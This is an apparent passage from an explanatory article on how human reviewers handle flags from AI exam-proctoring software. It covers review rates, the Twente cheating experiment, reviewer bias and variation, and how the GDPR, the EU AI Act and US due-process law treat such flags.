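Review rates for instructors, sessions and alerts aren't interchangeable. If ten instructors have ten flagged sessions each and every instructor opens one, all of the instructors have reviewed something, but only 10 per cent of the sessions have been reviewed. A session can also contain several alerts, so an instructor could open every flagged session and still ignore most of the alerts. Miller reported directly on the audit, so "alerts" is probably right for Iowa. ProctorU's written announcement is the better guide to the company's own data, and it refers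 to sessions.

Newer rates for university courses are hard to find, and the older ones aren't always comparable. The University of Otago in New Zealand used ExamSoft for some exams in the first semester of 2020. Gourley (2020) obtained the results through an official information request and reported them for the student magazine Critic in *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem*. The software flagged 6,670 of 8,188 exams, partly because the university had asked for broad criteria. The university's invigilators watched 351 videos, about 5 per cent of the flagged exams.

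Otago's rate of video review was lower than ProctorU's 11 per cent, but the video review followed a check of the written comments attached to the flags. If reading a comment counts as review, Otago's rate was much higher. Thirteen cases needed further investigation, and the university confirmed misconduct in ten. The process also delayed the grades of 87 students, at least 77 of whom were not found to have committed misconduct.

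At the other extreme, Duolingo says that a human proctor reviews every session of its English test. The company's claim is plausible for a business that sells a single test and employs people to review it. A lecturer with one large class lacks the staff and the same commercial reason to review every session.

Some instructors may also feel that the software has served its purpose before they open a recording. One medical instructor surveyed by Balash and colleagues valued the proctoring system because students believed it was always monitoring them, even when it was off. An instructor who mainly wants to deter cheating can do so without reviewing any flags. The outcome for a falsely flagged student then depends on how the instructor treats unreviewed flags.

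### What happens to the flags nobody reviews?

In the earlier example of an invented university with 1,000 exam sessions, the look-away detector flags 12 sessions with cheating and 98 honest ones. If instructors review a random 11 per cent of the flagged sessions and clear 90 per cent of the honest students they look at, they examine about 11 of the 98 false flags and clear about 10.

If the university acts on flags that nobody has reviewed, about 88 false flags stand. If it ignores unreviewed flags, about 1 false flag stands, but instructors see only 1 or 2 of the 12 sessions with cheating. The table shows the results for higher review rates, assuming equally good reviewers.

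| | 11% reviewed | 90% reviewed | 100% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags that reviewers clear | 10 | 79 | 88 |
| False flags that stand if the university acts on unreviewed flags | 88 | 19 | 10 |
| False flags that stand if the university ignores unreviewed flags | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Flagged sessions with cheating that someone sees | 1 or 2 | 11 | 12 |

Reviewing more flags protects innocent students only if the university would otherwise have acted on unreviewed flags. If the university ignores unreviewed flags, reviewing more of them catches more cheating but also exposes more innocent students to reviewers' mistakes. About 9 innocent students would face further questions if 90 per cent of flags were reviewed, compared with 1 if 11 per cent were reviewed.

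The Iowa auditors warned that misconduct might go undetected because flags were ignored, and the newspaper's account mentions no concern about innocent students. EFF was worried about instructors who act on flags they haven't checked.

Instructors who start with the sessions that have the highest suspicion scores, instead of picking at random, would find more than 1 or 2 of the cheating sessions if the score is any good.

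### Can reviewers clear a false flag?

The 90 per cent in the example is invented, but real reviewers do clear many flags, and some of the mistakes are easy to recognise. The University of Iowa's *Sample Messages* include one for a student whose recording had a high suspicion level. The instructor writes that sound in the room seems to have caused it and that they don't believe the student committed misconduct. The instructor also reminds the student to find a quiet place next time, so a correctly cleared flag can still worry the student.

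Reviewers cleared many more flags after the California bar exam, which ExamSoft proctored. According to EFF, more than 3,000 people, over a third of test takers, were flagged. Further review cleared 98 per cent of them and implicated 47. ExamSoft had told the senators that human proctors review its recordings and that a second person checks any discrepancies. EFF asks why nearly all the flags that reached the State Bar were false if proctors had already reviewed them.

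Perhaps ExamSoft's reviewers were marking anything unusual, while the State Bar was deciding whether someone had broken a rule. If so, adding another reviewer to look for anomalies would not have cleared many of these flags, because clearing them required someone to judge what the anomaly meant under the exam rules.

The 98 per cent figure does not measure accuracy either, because nobody knows how many of the people cleared had cheated. The same problem affects Otago's ten confirmed cases. To measure accuracy, researchers need recordings for which they already know whether the person cheated.

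### The Twente experiment

Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, created such recordings at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam on a first-year subject. They told six students to cheat, preferably by technical means, and allowed them to plan together. They told five to act nervous but answer honestly, and the other 19 to take the exam as they normally would.

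Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer for each student. They didn't know who had been told to cheat, but they could see Proctorio's results. How much they watched depended on the suspicion level, which runs from 0 to 100. They watched the whole recording if the level was above 30, clicked through the highlighted peaks if it was between 21 and 30, and only spot-checked the recording if it was 20 or lower.

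Under the default settings, nobody's suspicion level reached 60, the level Proctorio labels high. The reviewers caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The cheater they caught got answers from a friend over a voice call. Proctorio had locked her out several times as she tried to switch screens, and she had the highest suspicion level of the six.

The reviewers missed a student who used paper notes and photographed the exam with his phone. They also missed the students who ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that left the real one free for looking up answers. One of these students had a suspicion level of 13, among the lowest in the experiment, so his recording qualified for only a spot check. Judging by their suspicion levels, three of the six cheaters got at most a partial review. The other three should have had their whole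 recordings watched, but the reviewers still missed two of them.

The reviewers' comments help explain this. Laptop cameras didn't show what students were doing below the chest, and the room scans were often blurred or missed the desk. Full recordings were so boring that every reviewer ended up clicking on the software's highlights instead. The reviewers also noticed that Proctorio had flagged some students for looking away while they worked out a question on paper, as the calculus student did.

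Six cheaters are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. Catching one out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent. These students were also unusually skilled, had nothing to lose and could compare plans, which probably made them harder to catch. When Motherboard reported on the experiment, a Proctorio spokesperson pointed to three other studies with larger and more varied samples. That criticism of the sample is fair, but larger studies can measure the detection rate only if the researchers know which students cheated.

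The experiment provides less evidence about clearing false flags than about missing real cheating, because Proctorio rated no honest student as highly suspicious and so left reviewers no serious false flag to overturn. The reviewers did, however, wrongly suspect an honest student whom the software had classified correctly. Human review can therefore add false accusations as well as remove them.

Instructors using these products in real courses had similar difficulties. Ten of the 26 users Balash and colleagues surveyed said the tool had reported potential cheating. Three described inconsistencies in these reports, and the researchers counted at least one false positive and one false negative among them. Two instructors suspected that some students had cheated but couldn't tell which ones, even with the recordings.

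### How often do reviewers agree?

Even if reviewers are right on average, a student's outcome may depend on who reviews her recording. Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024), in *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments*, studied proctors on an online English test and found that they differ systematically. Some tend to be strict and others lenient.

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each check 50 innocent students whom the software has flagged. A strict reviewer who clears 80 per cent of them leaves 10 under suspicion, while a lenient one who clears 98 per cent leaves 1. Asking the strict reviewer to recheck their own decisions might not reveal the problem, because they could be consistently strict.

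Duolingo, whose English test the study examined, describes the variation as small to moderate, similar to the variation when medical professionals measure patients' breathing rates. Proctors agreed more often about plagiarism than about excessive looking away, probably because they can compare a suspicious answer with the text it seems to copy but have no similar way to check a glance. Which proctor reviews the case therefore matters more for a student flagged for looking away than for one accused of copying.

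The variation fell over time, and by one measure it more than halved for looking away. Duolingo attributes the drop to retraining proctors whose decisions were unusual, monitoring the variation each month and using automated tools. But greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. If a company retrains a proctor who was right to rarely report students for looking away, its reviewers will agree more but also make more mistakes.

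Research on grading is another reason not to treat human judgement as a reliable standard. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which examiners gave very different marks to the same work. In one, 28 graders marked computing work using the same rubric but showed almost no agreement, and individual graders were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. In British clinical examinations for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass or fail results.

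That paper also cites evidence that training doesn't remove the variation, whereas Duolingo reports a large reduction. Both can be true, since halving the variation still leaves some of it. Deciding whether someone broke a listed rule may also be easier to standardise than marking an answer. Universities rarely have a regular team like Duolingo's, which sees enough similar cases for managers to notice who is unusually strict.

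### Does a flag influence the person who reviews it?

A reviewer who sees "High" beside the calculus student's name may interpret her glance at the desk as a look at hidden notes. Without that label, the reviewer might just think she is writing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and a flag can give the reviewer that initial belief.

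Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, studied how human proctors interpret AI alerts for misconduct, including mistaken ones. Proctors could identify false positives, which supports the vendors' claim that people can catch the software's errors. But the researchers also observed confirmation bias and differences related to the test-taker's nationality. Human review seems to correct some false flags but uphold others for reasons unrelated to the recording.

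Removing the AI wouldn't necessarily make reviewers fairer. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* found that proctors' decisions generally favoured test-takers of similar nationality to their own and worked against others. This effect may have been weaker when decisions were based on AI signals than when they were based on human evaluation alone, although the researchers say this needs more study. An alert could therefore make a reviewer too suspicious of a wrongly flagged test-taker and still reduce the effect of nationality.

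High agreement with the software is also difficult to interpret. According to Duolingo, about 90 per cent of proctors agreed with its automated plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. This figure does not show whether the proctors checked the evidence and found that the detector was right, or accepted its answer too readily.

To measure directly how flags influence reviewers, researchers would need to show the same recordings to some reviewers with the flags and to others without them. Shih and colleagues proposed a comparison of this kind for gaze data. One proctor would mark suspicious moments in a recording using a plot of the student's gaze directions, and another would mark them without the plot. A simple threshold on the gaze angle would produce a third set of marks. A group of proctors would then review every marked moment without the plot, and their majority view would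 be treated as the correct answer.

The researchers had not yet run that experiment when they published the proposal in 2024, but they had let 11 proctors try the gaze plot on 300 sessions and fill in a survey. The responses were positive, including on whether the tool gave correct information. But proctors' confidence in a tool doesn't show that it improves their decisions, and too much confidence is part of the problem that the experiment would test. Under the researchers' plan, the group would also never see a moment that all three methods had missed.

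### What studies of other decisions suggest

Researchers have studied human checks on algorithms more closely in public services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-maltreatment hotline in the United States where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. The tool sometimes displayed a wrong score, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that people don't simply follow the tool's recommendations.

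The hotline staff had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. An instructor can have comparable information about an exam, such as the rule on scratch paper and the student's working and explanation. A vendor's reviewer who has only a webcam clip may have nothing that contradicts the flag. The hotline result therefore applies better to instructors who use what they know about the exam than to reviewers who see only the recording.

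*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, in the sense that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over biased decisions on childcare benefits had made them more alert to the risk of discrimination.

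For exams, this suggests that a flag may be most dangerous when it matches a suspicion the instructor already has. Shih and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. In one, public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement, and in the other, psychologists were more accepting of AI advice that matched their own view. An instructor may readily dismiss a look-away flag for a student she trusts but treat an identical flag as proof against one she doesn't, and her overall rate of clearing flags could still look reasonable.

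Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people generally can't perform the oversight such policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools seem acceptable without fixing them. An instructor who can replay a recording and question the student is better placed than many of the officials in that debate. But the review rates at ProctorU's customers and in most of the audited Iowa courses support part of Green's argument for a more basic reason, which is that a person can't judge a recording without opening it.

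### The Dartmouth case

People can also make mistakes when they interpret automated data. In 2021, Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine accused 17 students of cheating, based on data from Canvas, the website where students found their course materials. eCampus News, citing the New York Times, reports that critics protested, saying that technology alone was an unreliable way to find cheating.

Canvas logs list when a device requested a course page. Canvas is not exam-monitoring software, and its logs don't label students as suspicious. Staff at the school saw page requests during exams and inferred that students had been looking up material. But a page left open on a phone or a second computer can send requests when nobody is looking at it. The school dropped the charges in June 2021.

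People examined the data and decided to accuse the students, so the critics' complaint about "technology alone" is not quite accurate. The reviewers' error was like inferring "she was reading notes" from "she looked away". Someone reading a log has even less evidence than someone watching a video, who can at least see a pencil moving. Adding another reviewer won't correct the mistake if that person also believes that a page request means a person opened the page.

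Technical knowledge matters for proctored exams too, since the products also log events on the student's computer. A reviewer who sees that the exam window lost focus needs to know whether a notification or a software update could have caused it. For such a flag, someone with technical knowledge may be more useful than an instructor who knows the student well.

### Why reviewing flags can't find unflagged cheating

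At Hogeschool Utrecht, according to its *F.A.Q* on Proctorio, reviewers look only at the moments when the software has detected abnormal behaviour. This saves a great deal of time, but even a perfect reviewer can't find cheating that the software didn't flag. The share of cheating that such a process catches is the share that the software flags, multiplied by the share of those flags that someone reviews, multiplied by the share of the reviewed flags that the reviewer recognises as cheating.

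In the invented university, the detector flags 12 of the 20 sessions with cheating. If reviewers check 11 per cent of flagged sessions and recognise 90 per cent of the cheating they see, the university catches about 1 of the 20. If they check every flagged session, it catches about 11. To catch more than 12, the university would have to review sessions without flags, because the detector misses the other 8.

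Bergmans and colleagues tested a recommendation from the Technical University of Eindhoven that reviewers always check the top 20 per cent of suspicion levels. Only one of their six cheaters ranked that high under Proctorio's default settings. Two more did when the researchers gave extra weight to sound or keyboard use, but the human reviewers had already cleared both. For the remaining three, the researchers tried to design settings around each cheater, knowing who had cheated, but couldn't get any of them into the top 20 per cent.

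A university can flag more sessions so that the software misses fewer cheaters. Otago did this, but its invigilators then watched the video for only a small share of the flagged exams. Cheating can still go undetected when staff don't have time to review all the flagged sessions.

Reviewing only flagged sessions also hides the cheating that the software misses. An instructor sees the cheaters it caught and the honest students it flagged by mistake, but every case of cheating she finds will have had a flag, so the software will seem to have caught them all. To find missed cases, she would have to review some unflagged recordings, and even then a student's phone might be just below the edge of the picture.

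## When does the law count the decision as a human one?

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them "similarly significantly". A student can therefore rely on Article 22 only if there was a decision, no person played a real part in it, and it had serious consequences for her.

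The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards. A university that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the student ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

### How much does the reviewer have to do?

EU regulators addressed token review in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains in its summary, *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp what the software produces. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth adds in its own summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual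 Decision-Making and Profiling*, that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has provided.

According to guidelines quoted in Zwenneblog (2022), a set of Dutch law slides, a decision isn't solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. In the calculus student's case, these factors would include the rule on scratch paper, the recording and her own explanation. An instructor who looks only at the score and clicks "refer" has considered none of them.

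The slides also cite a February 2021 judgment in which the Amsterdam District Court treated Uber's decisions about drivers' alleged breaches of its terms as automated. The court ruled by default, without hearing Uber's side. But in a contested case in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in deactivating the accounts of several drivers accused of fraud. The accusations against those drivers began with software, as they do for students in misconduct cases that start with an exam flag.

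The effect on the person must also be serious. IAPP gives interference with voting or with contractual rights as examples of legal effects, and notes that a "similarly significant" effect need not be a legal one. The guidelines' examples of significant decisions include those that affect access to education, such as university admissions. Expulsion would almost certainly qualify, and a failed course that delays graduation probably would too. A flag that nobody acts on would not qualify. A referral for investigation is harder to classify.

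### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

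Proctorio made much the same argument to the US senators. The argument failed for SCHUFA in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it.

They reached this conclusion by checking each condition of Article 22. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as reliability or behaviour. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

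The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant meaningful information about how its scoring worked, and the bank generally wouldn't have that information to give. The ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the affected person never objects.

The ruling depends on the German court's finding that the score played a determining role in whether people got credit, so it doesn't make every score a decision. If a bank had treated the score as one item among many and often lent to people with low scores, the case could have gone the other way.

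### Applying the test to a suspicion score

None of the rulings cited here applies SCHUFA to a suspicion score, so this part is analysis, not settled law.

Suppose an instructor sees that the calculus student has a high score, opens the recording and watches her write on the permitted paper. The instructor has the authority to drop the matter, knows the exam rules and has considered evidence beyond the score. Whether the instructor clears her or refers her, the decision is a human one. A wrong decision would still count as human, because Article 22 doesn't require the reviewer to be right.

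A second instructor refers every student whose score is above 15, without opening any recordings. In the earlier invented example, nine flagged glances gave the calculus student a score of 18, so she is referred. The instructor chose the cutoff, but nobody has considered the student's conduct, so the referral itself looks solely automated.

Whether the referral breaches Article 22 depends on its effect. If a committee watches the recording and hears from the student, the referral has only started an inquiry. If the committee sees a score of 18 and finds nearly everyone above the cutoff guilty, its role resembles that of the banks in SCHUFA, and the score has probably determined the outcome. A high rate of guilty findings would not prove this by itself, since the recordings might show real cheating. A court would need to know what the committee looked at.

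A referral can also harm a student before any hearing. If the university withholds her grade for months and she loses a job or a place on another course as a result, she could argue that the referral alone significantly affected her.

When software removes a student from an exam under a preset rule, the decision also looks solely automated. The effect is probably too small for Article 22 if she can rejoin within a minute, but probably large enough if she fails the course because she can't rejoin or resit.

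Exams often differ from credit scoring in who is legally responsible for the score. SCHUFA was a separate company that sold scores to banks, and the judges specifically cited the risk of a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved. A proctoring vendor often handles data on the university's instructions, which makes the university legally responsible for both the score and the decision. There is then less need to treat the score as a decision in itself. But the practical problem is similar, because an instructor who must explain a score may not know what the head-movement detector measured or how the vendor combined the results.

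### Proctorio in the Amsterdam courts

Two student councils and a student at the University of Amsterdam asked the courts to stop the university from using Proctorio. The district court refused in June 2020. According to Cursor's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software*, the software automatically reported suspicious activity, after which an invigilator "can" review the data.

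The students lost again on appeal in June 2021. The university told the court that a visual check always follows when the software detects unusual behaviour, which is a stronger safeguard than a check that merely may follow. The court accepted this account. *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021* (Eskens, 2021) contains an abridged version of the judgment and a commentary.

But it did so while considering whether the university collected more data than it needed, so the passage isn't a ruling on Article 22. The students had suggested recording only now and then, or blurring part of the picture. The court answered that this would make it harder to establish afterwards whether someone had cheated. It also said the visual check required the full video, sound and screen data, so human review helped to justify more recording.

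The students also suspected that Proctorio tracked eye movements and recognised faces. The court found no concrete evidence that it did, and held that technical possibility alone was not enough. The university told students in its manual that Proctorio determined whether they were "looking away from the screen a lot", but a detector can estimate that from head position alone.

These were proceedings for urgent provisional relief during the pandemic. The university had decided to use Proctorio only for exams with no suitable alternative, and the court accepted that some tests of factual recall had none. The court said the debate would be entirely different if the need for online exams disappeared. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the Dutch education minister later cited the judgment as showing that institutions can arrange proctoring in line with the GDPR. That is a fair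 reading, but it doesn't mean that every use of Proctorio is lawful.

Eskens, a Dutch legal scholar, thought the court had too readily compared proctoring software to an invigilator in a hall, who observes students only in broad terms. She also thought the university's argument did not justify proctoring in courses where students must show their own insight. In her earlier comment on the first ruling, *De wettelijke mogelijkheden voor online proctoring door universiteiten zijn zeer beperkt* (Eskens, 2020), she had argued that the exam rules were too unclear to support surveillance of students' bedrooms. She also explained that consent is a weak legal basis because students depend on the university for their degrees, so their consent is free only if they have a real alternative.

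*Rapport definitieve bevindingen*, a pandemic-era Dutch report on proctoring, describes another option for students. If a student objects and the institution can't show that its interests outweigh hers, it must offer a suitable alternative that doesn't, for example, disproportionately delay her studies. This right doesn't depend on whether a person or a program made any decision, so she can use it before the exam, when the software hasn't flagged anything.

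Eskens regretted that the Amsterdam case had not dealt with the software's effect on people of colour. That issue reached the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in another student's case. According to VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the institute found no discrimination by Proctorio in her individual case, but found that the university had not handled her complaint carefully enough.

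### The Erfurt ruling of 2025

A German appeal court addressed Article 22 directly in November 2025. A student teacher had taken 12 remote exams, some of them practice tests, at the University of Erfurt in 2020 and 2021. The exam software WISEflow photographed her face at irregular intervals and used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare the pictures with a reference photo. The software would alert the supervising examiner if the match fell below 99 per cent, which hers never did. After an alert, the examiner was supposed to hear the student's explanation and, if necessary, begin misconduct proceedings.

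She argued that even the choice to begin proceedings would significantly affect a student, because suspicion of cheating could damage her relationship with the university for a long time. The Thüringer OLG (2025), the higher regional court of Thuringia, disagreed. In its view, a low match only provided a basis for checking whether someone had cheated, and was neither a legally effective decision nor a comparable burden on the student.

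Of these rulings, this one is the closest to the case of an instructor who refers every student above a cutoff, and it favours the university. A flag that leads to a proper inquiry is probably not a decision under Article 22. But the court relied on what the examiner was supposed to do after an alert, and this had never been tested with an actual alert. The ruling's short passage on Article 22 also doesn't discuss SCHUFA. A student whose examiner accepted every alert without a hearing would have a much stronger case.

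The university still lost part of the case. Comparing the student's face with the reference photo meant processing biometric data, for which the GDPR generally requires explicit consent or another specific exception. The student's choice to take the exam at home did not count as explicit consent. The court awarded her €200 for the distress this caused.

The court's explanation of that distress shows why a human decision at the end may not reassure students. When a person watches by video, the court reasoned, an examiner starts an inquiry only after seeing something suspicious. With face matching, the software starts the inquiry, and a student may feel at the mercy of the technology. The student had said she feared moving her head in a way that lowered the match. The court kept the award small partly because an alert would have led only to a check, and partly because she had probably become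 used to the system as she took more exams without an alert.

### Bocconi and the limits of a human decision

By contrast, Italy's data-protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 in September 2021 over its use of Respondus software during the pandemic. Portolano Cavallo's *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing* explains that the authority acted on a student's complaint and found that the university had processed biometric data and profiled students without a proper legal basis. The privacy notice also did not clearly state how long the university kept the data, and was vague about transfers to the United States.

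The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists the provisions cited in the Bocconi decision, and Article 22 isn't among them. The listed articles cover matters such as data minimisation, information for students and impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's risks before using it. Bocconi could therefore have had a professor watch every recording in full and still have faced most of these objections.

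The same authority has penalised another Italian university, eCampus, for using facial recognition to check attendance in online training. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor sanctions eCampus on facial recognition in online training* reports that less invasive ways of checking attendance existed and that eCampus had not carried out an impact assessment. The case didn't involve exams, but a university planning to check identity by comparing faces would have to address the same two points.

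In Erfurt and at Bocconi, students or regulators succeeded by challenging how the university collected and analysed data, not by showing that software had made the final decision. That may also be the better argument for a student who doesn't want software to analyse her face, because Article 22 protects her from a certain kind of decision but doesn't stop a detector from running.

### What the AI Act requires of people who oversee the software

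The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with proctoring software more directly, listing AI systems intended to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests as high-risk. The Act allows high-risk systems but places extra duties on the company that supplies the system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

The Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. A vendor might claim this exemption by arguing that its software only prepares material for a human reviewer. However, a suspicion score evaluates a student's behaviour from her personal data, so it probably counts as profiling, although this conclusion is also analysis and not a ruling.

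Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
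- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the university, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overloaded instructor with no training in the software hardly fits that description. The university must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor how the system performs and tell students that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

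Together these articles cover more than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only if nobody had a meaningful part in the decision. The AI Act's duties apply even if an instructor carefully reviews every flag. Article 86 of the Act can also apply to human decisions. It gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role when an organisation takes certain seriously adverse decisions based on a high-risk system's output.

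None of this gives an individual instructor a right to disable one detector. Article 14 places a duty on the provider, covering the system as a whole and its output. If the overseer can dismiss every look-away flag and stop the monitoring, the product may comply without a separate switch for that detector. The deployer also chooses the overseer. If a university gave the job to a central office, the instructor would have no special power under Article 14.

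The Act could still help an instructor who wants to be able to switch off a detector. The university has a duty to monitor the system and would need to tell the provider about a risk it finds, such as a look-away detector that keeps flagging students who write on permitted paper. Switching off the detector would be one sensible response, but the Act also allows others, such as changing the sensitivity level or giving reviewers better instructions.

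These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the new date for listed uses such as exam monitoring is 2 December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 also exempted high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly, and set a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The product a university uses now may therefore not have to meet the new standards when they take effect. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

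### Eye tracking and the ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban mainly to the imbalance of power in those places, where workers and students are especially vulnerable.

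The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) permit eye tracking to detect unauthorised material in an online exam, as long as the system doesn't infer emotions. EPALE, the EU's online platform for adult learning, lists this among the permitted uses. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a university that ignored them would take a considerable risk.

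Whether the ban applies depends on what the software reports. A flag such as "looked left for four seconds" describes only a movement, but the ban would probably cover "appeared anxious" if the software inferred that emotion from the student's face or voice during an exam. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives a similar case from the guidelines, in which an institution uses emotion recognition in admission tests. The ban covers only AI systems, so it doesn't apply to an instructor who watches the recording and thinks the student looks nervous, although nervousness is poor evidence of cheating in either case.

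Some flags fall between these examples. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal blog post, argues that the ban also covers inferences about intentions, so a label such as "likely intent to glance off-screen" could be unlawful. But Article 5(1)(f), as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, mentions only emotions. The word "intentions" appears in the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Unless a court settles the point, a vendor would be safer describing the movement and leaving its meaning to the reviewer.

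The Commission's position on eye tracking means only that the practice isn't banned. It doesn't remove a system from the high-risk list, show that its flags are accurate, or supply the legal basis that Bocconi lacked.

### Protections in the United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. A student accused of cheating relies mainly on her institution's procedures and, at a public university, on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving people of liberty or property without due process. The court in the Ohio room-scan case instead applied the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

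Two older cases set out the basic requirements. In *Dixon v. Alabama State Board of Education* (1961), a federal appeals court held that a public college must give students notice and some opportunity for a hearing before expelling them for misconduct. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a school suspending students for up to ten days must tell them the charges and, if they deny the charges, explain the evidence and hear their side.

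Neither case requires a person to review the software's output before a student is accused. If an instructor at a public university refers every score above a cutoff, due process concerns what happens after the referral, such as whether the student learns that the accusation rests on nine look-away flags and can answer that she was using permitted paper. A fair hearing could correct the referral. A hearing where nobody explains how the software produced the score would be harder to defend, but neither case establishes how much technical detail a university must disclose.

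The type of decision also matters. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court required less procedure when a university dismisses a student for poor academic performance than for misconduct, because academic performance is a matter of expert judgement. That reasoning applies less to an accusation of cheating, which is mostly a dispute about facts.

The Texas Supreme Court drew that distinction in *University of Texas Medical School at Houston v. Than* (1995). Proctors had reported a medical student for looking at another student's answers. After hearing the evidence, the hearing officer inspected the exam room with the official who had presented the case against the student, but the school didn't let the student attend. The court held that excluding him had denied him due process under the Texas constitution. A hearing panel that watched a proctoring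 video with the instructor, but without the student, might face a similar objection. The ruling binds only courts in Texas.

Private universities generally don't have to provide constitutional due process, so their students depend on the procedures the university has promised, which students may be able to enforce as a contract. At both public and private universities, written rules can protect students better than the constitutional minimum does. For example, Ohio State refuses to treat Honorlock's AI flags as evidence, although the Constitution contains no such rule.

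In the EU, the calculus student could therefore ask whether anyone with the power to clear her had considered anything besides the score, and whether the university was allowed to analyse her face. At a public university in the United States, she would instead ask to see the evidence and respond to it before the university penalised her.

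## What makes human review more effective?

A legally required review of a flag protects the calculus student only if the reviewer can tell when the flag is wrong. The reviewer may not know that the student was allowed to use paper, may trust the software's label too readily, or may be stricter than the colleague who reviews the next student. Different changes to the review process address these problems, and some have much better evidence than others.

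### Barring the flag as evidence

Ohio State's rule against using AI flags as evidence stops a committee from treating them as proof. Duolingo has tested a similar rule on its own proctors. Belzak and colleagues took 170 finished test sessions in which nobody had found misconduct and added a fake alert to each for "copy-typing" (typing out an answer from another source). Trained proctors reviewed these sessions as part of their normal work, without knowing that any alerts were fake. They should have rejected every alert but rejected only about half.

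In March 2025, the company told proctors not to uphold a copy-typing alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. It also changed the list of suspicious behaviours, removing irregular typing and adding the presence of an outside resource. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July with 170 different sessions, proctors rejected 71 per cent of the fake alerts.

Stricter instructions may also let more cheating through. Proctors rejected 13 per cent of the alerts the detector had really produced, up from 9 per cent before the new instructions. Nobody knows how many of the flagged test-takers had cheated, so the extra rejections could be mistakes or corrections of false alarms. The two rounds were also months apart, so something besides the instructions may have contributed to the change.

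Even under the new rule, trained proctors confirmed 29 per cent of fake alerts. The revised list still included irregular eye movements, so a proctor could have confirmed a fake alert because the student looked up to think. A university that bars flags as evidence should also say that looking away is not enough to confirm one. A phone in use or a voice reading out answers would be much better evidence.

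### Trained first reviewers

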